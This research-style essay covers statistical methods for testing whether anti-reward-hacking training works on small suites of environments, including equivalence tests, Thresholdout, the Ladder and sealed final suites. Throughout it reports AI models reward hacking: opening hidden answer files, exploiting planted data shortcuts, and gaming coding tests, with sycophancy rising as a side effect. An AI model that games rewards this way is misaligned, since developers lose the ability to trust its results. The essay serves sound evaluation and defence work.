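Failing to find a loss doesn't show that there is none, even with a better test of the difference. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains a remedy from drug research, where a company may need to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. The researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference that would still not matter, and must then use the data to reject the assumption that the true difference is at least that large. A study with too little data can't do this, so the researcher can no longer pass by collecting less.

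An equivalence test does this in both directions, with two one-sided tests. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends using the stricter 95% interval and declaring the margin before running anything. A non-inferiority test checks only one direction, which is usually enough here, because it isn't a problem if an anti-hacking method also makes the model better at mathematics.

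A result can also be neither significantly different from zero nor statistically equivalent to it. Lakens calls this outcome undetermined, and most small studies would have to report it.

The sample size depends on the margin and on how often two models disagree. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calculates it for models tested on the same items:

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × d/m²

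Here d is the share of items that only one of the two models gets right, and m is the margin. At the disagreement rates typical between compressed models and their originals, a 2-point margin requires 1,184 items for GSM8K, 800 for IFEval and 2,164 for MMLU. These counts assume that the true difference is zero, and they give 80% power for a non-inferiority test. Singh presents them for an equivalence test, where they give only about 60% power because both one-sided tests have to succeed. By Lakens's formula, 80% power for an equivalence test on GSM8K requires about 1,640 items.

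Chen's team would have needed fewer items for a wider margin. If training changed as few answers as compression does, about 190 GSM8K problems would be enough to rule out a 5-point loss. Anti-hacking training probably changes more, and if the two models disagreed on 20% of problems, the check would need about 500. The team kept its tests short because it ran them on every submitted method. It could have used the short tests during the search and run a longer one on only the ten winners.

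The test is much more expensive when applied to hacking itself. A model trained without the loophole has practically nothing to exploit, so a team that wants to show its method is within 10 points of that baseline needs to show that the method's true breakout rate is below 10%. As calculated earlier, this takes 29 clean runs, which would cost about $1,200 at the prices above. A method with a true breakout rate of 2% would produce 29 clean runs only 56% of the time. If the team decides in advance to allow one failure, it needs 46 runs, and the same method would pass 77% of the time.

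A test with a 10-point margin needs about 57 environments if the standard deviation is 30 points. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) derives a non-inferiority test for clustered data, but the result relies on large samples, so it doesn't make five clusters sufficient.

Choosing the margin is the hard part. Lakens suggests that researchers use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect when nothing else determines the margin. That is a poor rule for safety claims because a team with five environments could call a 50-point increase in hacking negligible. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids the choice by reporting the tightest margin its data support and leaves readers to decide whether it is tight enough. For three clean runs, that margin is 63 points.

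### What small studies can still claim

Researchers may reply that early work can't afford such samples. Thaman makes this argument about frontier models, where the price of each episode limits the sample to about the size used in comparable studies. Thaman also advises treating small differences between similar models as hints of direction at most. Chen's team calls its single-run comparisons suggestive.

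The reply is fair for frontier models and for long training runs. It is weaker for small ones, where 54 runs cost about as much as 15 hours of a researcher's time at the rate Chen's team paid. Even when a better comparison would be too expensive, an underpowered one is not evidence that two methods are equal.

Exploratory work can still establish a lot. One hacked run proves that a method doesn't always prevent hacking, and one transcript proves that a model can find a particular exploit. Very large effects take few runs to detect, as the perfect split with four runs per arm shows. *Steering RL Training* traced failures step by step, such as a penalty too small to outweigh the reward from hacking. Each came from one or two runs, so they don't show how common the problem is, but they are useful as explanations to test.

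For anything else, a small study should state the smallest effect it could have detected and publish the result of every run in every environment, including null results, so that others can combine the data. Nine teams with three runs per arm would together have the 27 per arm that the exact test requires, provided they tested the same method in the same setting and published their failures as well as their successes.

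## Ways to protect a small suite from repeated use

Statisticians and competition organisers have devised several ways to reuse a test set safely. Most assume thousands of test items, and only some work with five to twenty environments. Some remove the error that comes from luck in a single training run, while others remove the error that comes from fitting a method to the particular environments in the suite.

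### Thresholdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* proposes an algorithm called Thresholdout, which controls all access to the holdout set. The analyst also has an open set of data to explore freely. For a team working on reward hacking, this could be a second suite used for development. Thresholdout handles each method the analyst submits as follows:

1. Compute the method's score on both sets.
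2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, which includes a random amount, return the score on the open set.
3. If they differ by more, return the holdout score plus random noise, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

A method that does equally well on both sets therefore reveals almost nothing about the holdout set. In the earlier simulation with useless variables, this prevented the false accuracy of 63%.

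To guarantee accurate answers for 20 variants, with a budget of one, 95% confidence and a tolerance of 20 percentage points, the paper's theorem requires about 283,000 independent environments. A team could get the same accuracy by using new environments for every variant. This would take about 1,670 environments in total, or 84 per variant, according to a formula in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019). *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2019) found the same problem across this family of methods, whose proven guarantees improve on using fresh data only when both the dataset and the number of rounds are large.

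These guarantees are pessimistic, and the simulation used much looser settings. Its threshold was 0.04, four times the standard error of the correlations it checked on 10,000 examples. The same ratio on a small suite of yes-or-no results gives:

| Environments | Standard error (points) | Threshold (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 | 89 |
| 10 | 16 | 63 |
| 20 | 11 | 45 |

With five environments, a variant could pass the whole development suite but only one held-out environment, and Thresholdout would usually report a score of 100%. A lower threshold would catch this, but chance differences would also exceed it and soon use up the budget. The noise is also a problem because each environment moves the score by 20 points, so the noise has to be about that large to hide one environment's result.

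### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competition leaderboards, where only the best score so far matters. One version needs no settings:

1. Publish the first submission's score.
2. Compare each later submission with the current best, item by item, and calculate the standard error of the average difference.
3. If the new submission is better by more than one standard error, publish its score and make it the current best.
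4. Otherwise, publish the old score again.

On 4,000 labels, this blocked most of the bias from the majority-vote attack. For yes-or-no results, step 3 reduces to a simple rule. Suppose a new variant passes *a* environments that the current best fails, and fails *b* that it passes. The Ladder publishes the new score only if *a* is larger than *b* and

(a − b)² > a + b

A variant that fixes one more environment and changes nothing else never meets this condition, because 1 is not greater than 1. So a variant that passes all five environments can't replace one that passes four.

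In the running example, this rule lowers the expected best score after 20 variants from 0.89 to 0.80, while the true value is still 0.50. It also holds back good variants, which can't replace one that scored four out of five by luck. With 20 environments, if two variants get different results in ten of them, the new one has to win at least seven of those ten, a gain of 20 points. The formal guarantee, which applies to a version of the rule with a fixed step, needs about 450 environments to keep the published score within 40 points of the true value.

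Neither algorithm addresses the luck of the run, since both compare scores without asking whether a second training run would reproduce them.

### Revealing only pass or fail

A cruder safeguard works better on small suites. *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) proposes telling analysts only whether a hypothesis passed a test on the holdout set, without a score or p-value. If analysts make at most s attempts and stop after k passes, the chance of accepting any false hypothesis is at most sᵏ × p, where p is the chance that a given false hypothesis passes.

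A team that stops at its first pass has k = 1, so 20 attempts multiply the error rate by 20. The next table applies this to useless variants, which fix 50% of environments, and shows how often a good variant, which fixes 90%, would pass:

| Environments | Needed to pass | One useless variant passes | Any of 20 passes, at most | A good variant passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.1% | 63% | 59% |
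| 10 | 10 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 35% |
| 10 | 9 | 1.1% | 21% | 74% |
| 20 | 17 | 0.13% | 2.6% | 87% |

With 20 environments, the team can make 20 attempts, keep the error rate below 5% and still recognise most good variants. With ten, it has to choose between false passes and missed successes. With five, it can make only one attempt if the error rate is to stay below 5%. A variant that fixes 80% of environments would still pass the 20-environment rule 41% of the time, so a pass is evidence only that the variant fixes more than 50%.

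The stopping rule is essential. If the team continues until a second variant passes, the bound for 20 environments rises from 2.6% to 52%.

*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) develops a more efficient version for medical software. It divides the permitted error rate among all the modifications a developer might test. When one modification passes, its share goes to later tests, which makes them easier to pass. This helps only if the suite is large enough for a result to pass with a fraction of the permitted error rate. With five environments, even a perfect result has a one-sided p-value of 1/32, or about 0.031, so it would fail if the usual 0.05 were split equally between two tests, leaving 0.025 for each.

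Pass-or-fail feedback limits how closely a team can fit its method to the suite. Chance still affects the result of each run, and the figures in the table rely on the assumption that results in different environments are independent. Pass-or-fail feedback also hides which exploits the model still uses, so the team needs another suite for diagnosing failures.

### A sealed final suite

In its 2024 guidelines for measuring what a model is capable of, the evaluation group METR recommended that evaluators improve their prompts, tools and fine-tuning on a development suite, then evaluate on a separate test suite.

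The guidelines let evaluators fix crashes and formatting bugs at any time, even during the final test, because such fixes would work on any task. If the model reasons badly about a technical concept, evaluators may try to improve it only on the development suite, and must leave any failures that remain in the final test. An outside reviewer can read the transcripts to check that they followed these rules. In an exploit suite, the team could fix a broken file watcher, but would have to count it as a failure if the model opened an answer file.

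METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way and describes its recommendations as informed guesses. One of its checks, which treats a development score much higher than the sealed score as a possible sign of overfitting, is also weak on small suites. With five environments in each suite, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of up to 32 points. A method could pass all five development environments and only two of the sealed ones, and the difference would still not be statistically significant at the usual level.

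A sealed suite removes the error from overfitting if its environments differ from those used for development, but it doesn't remove random variation between runs. A team that changes its method after seeing the result needs a new sealed suite for the next version.

### Splitting ten exploit types

Suppose the team has ten exploit types and 20 variants, of which one fixes 90% of types and the rest fix 50%. More development types make it easier to find the good variant, but leave fewer for the final test:

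| Development types | Sealed types | Chance of choosing the good variant | Upper limit on hacking after a clean final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 81% | no test |
| 7 | 3 | 65% | 71% |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 52% |
| 3 | 7 | 27% | 41% |
| 0 | 10 | 5% | 31% |

If the model hacked in none of the sealed exploit types, the upper limit is the top of the two-sided 95% interval for the share of exploit types in which it would hack.

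If the team splits the types five and five, it has an even chance of choosing the right variant, and its final test can't rule out hacking on half of all exploit types. Sealed types should still take priority if the team wants to claim generalization. With five sealed types, the team will usually find out if it has chosen a useless variant, because such a variant has only a 3% chance of passing them all. With none, it won't find out.

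The team may be able to avoid this trade-off by sealing all ten exploit types and developing on public suites or on the exploits it already trains on. This is worth trying first, although some public suites may share exploit types with the sealed suite.

### Leaving out one exploit type at a time

Another option is to use every type for both training and testing. The team trains a model on nine types, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until it has left out each type once. The final average covers ten types instead of five.

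Leaving out each exploit type in turn takes one full training run per type. *LatentGym* (2026), a testbed for learning across tasks, used four runs of about 650 steps to leave out each of its four environments. With ten types and ten seeds, a team would need 100 runs per method, or about $4,100 at the $41 per run estimated earlier. Averaging over seeds reduces the effect of random variation between runs.

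In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) trained a program to detect reward hacking in transcripts, leaving out each of six data sources in turn and testing on the one left out. Training improved average detection on five of the six. If training were equally likely to help or hurt, there would be an 11% chance of improvement on at least five, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. They then tried reinforcement learning on the source where the first method had failed, and detection improved slightly. That result comes from one seed, and they chose the source because of its earlier score, so it is a recheck rather than a new held-out test.

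Leaving out one type has a more serious problem for anti-hacking methods, because the researcher may have designed the method to handle that type. In the earlier example, the researcher saw a model open an answer file and penalised opening files outside the task folder. When the team later leaves the answer-file type out of the training data, the method still includes that penalty, so the model does well on the left-out type. If the researcher has seen all ten types, all ten tests can have this flaw.

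To fix this, the team would have to redesign the method for each test without knowledge of the exploit type left out. Unlike people, AI agents can start each redesign with no memory of the earlier ones. Ten separate searches, each using five agents for 48 hours, would cost about $9,600 at the $4 per agent-hour that Chen's team reported. Even then, the training data for the agents' underlying model may have included descriptions of the exploits.

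### New seeds, counted looks and a fixed analysis

Retraining the winner with new seeds works on a suite of any size and costs about $410 for ten small runs. It removes the effect of a lucky seed from the winner's score, but not the effect of overfitting to the suite. The team should report the average of the new runs alone, because it chose the original run for its high score. If the team retrains three finalists and picks the best, it has selected again and needs another set of seeds to score that pick.

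Limiting the number of looks at the suite reduces both errors, because it gives the team fewer lucky runs to choose from and fewer chances to adjust its method. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, advises researchers to consult a test set as rarely as possible and to take more care when it is small. Publishing the number of looks lets readers correct for the bias, though it doesn't reduce it. The count should include abandoned variants, reruns and partial results. For a public suite, it should also include looks by other groups whose findings shaped the method, although nobody can count those exactly.

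Fixing the analysis in advance prevents a team from choosing a favourable cut-off or discarding inconvenient runs after seeing the results. Nakkiran and Błasiok point out that committing to an analysis normally stops scientists from exploring their data. A team with a development suite can explore that suite first, then write down its chosen variant, number of seeds, cut-off and confidence interval before opening the sealed suite. This takes almost no extra work and suits a suite of any size, but it can't remove overfitting or luck that has already influenced the choice of variant.

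### Building more environments

Most of these safeguards become much more useful as a suite grows from five environments to 20. Hack-Verifiable TextArena, the benchmark released with *Hack-Verifiable Environments* in May 2026, shows how designers can add environments with little work. Its wrapper gives the model a mock file system with eight commands for tasks such as listing a folder or reading a file. To add the hidden-solution exploit to a new game, a designer mainly has to place the answer in a file.

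The benchmark has 13 games, each with a solution hidden in a file, and six levels of difficulty for finding it. At the easiest level, the prompt gives the file's location. At the hardest, the file is encrypted and the key is in another folder. This makes 78 possible environments, but all of them test whether a model will read an answer file. Planted bugs are more varied, but designers have to write each one for a specific game.

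In Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, the effect of generating many variants is easy to measure. They gave each of seven AI agents 180 machine-learning tasks with shortcuts planted in the data. The tasks differ in their random numbers, dataset size and prompt, but contain only three families of shortcut:

| Shortcut | Hacking rate |
|---|---|
| Looking up a user or device that also appears in the training data | 82.5% |
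| Copying the answer from a near-duplicate row | 72.5% |
| Fitting random labels in the public test set | 16.3% |

The average is 57.1%, with a published margin of 2.6 points. That margin is reasonable for these three shortcuts. A claim about other shortcuts has only three observations behind it, and a t-interval gives a margin of 89 points. Generating another thousand variants would make each of the three rates more precise but would barely shrink the 89-point margin.

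Teams can also look for flaws in existing tasks instead of planting their own. For *Terminal Wrench*, researchers told models to look for ways to cheat on 1,860 tasks, ran more than 40,000 trials, and confirmed 331 tasks as hackable. Flaws that nobody planted are probably more like the ones a developer will miss. But this search finds only flaws that current models can exploit, and a future model may find others.

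### Checking whether new environments are different

The formula for effective sample size gives the number of independent environments that a set of variants is equivalent to. Suppose a team makes ten variants of each of five exploits. If the correlation between variants of the same exploit is 0.8, the 50 environments are equivalent to 50/(1 + 9 × 0.8), or about six independent ones. If the correlation is 0.3, they are equivalent to about 14.

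One way to check whether exploits differ is to train on one and test on another. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* did this with detectors, scored so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Transfer between sycophancy and padded answers scored 0.75 to 0.77, but transfer to or from coding exploits scored only 0.55 to 0.62. This suggests that coding exploits are a separate type. Yet when a model was trained to game coding tests, its sycophancy rate also rose, from 36.2% to 58.7%. Detectors can therefore transfer poorly between two exploits even though learning one encourages the other.

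Transfer is also ambiguous when the team tests an anti-hacking method. If training against one exploit prevents another, the two exploits may be nearly the same, or the method may generalize well. Comparing several methods helps separate these explanations. The team can subtract each method's average improvement and check whether the remaining differences in the two environments rise and fall together. If they do for nearly every method, the second environment adds little information.

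Researchers can run a similar check on released models before any anti-hacking method exists. Across the 12 models on the *Hack-Verifiable Environments* leaderboard, hacking rates for hidden solutions and planted bugs have a correlation of 0.01. The rates for reading an opponent's prompt and for editing it, two exploits that involve files in the same folder, have a correlation of 0.41. The first pair look like separate types, and the second pair overlap somewhat, though 12 models are too few to measure either correlation precisely.

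If the suite is sealed, someone outside the team should run this check on released models and report only which environments are near-duplicates. Otherwise the researchers would learn which exploits the suite contains before they finish designing the method.
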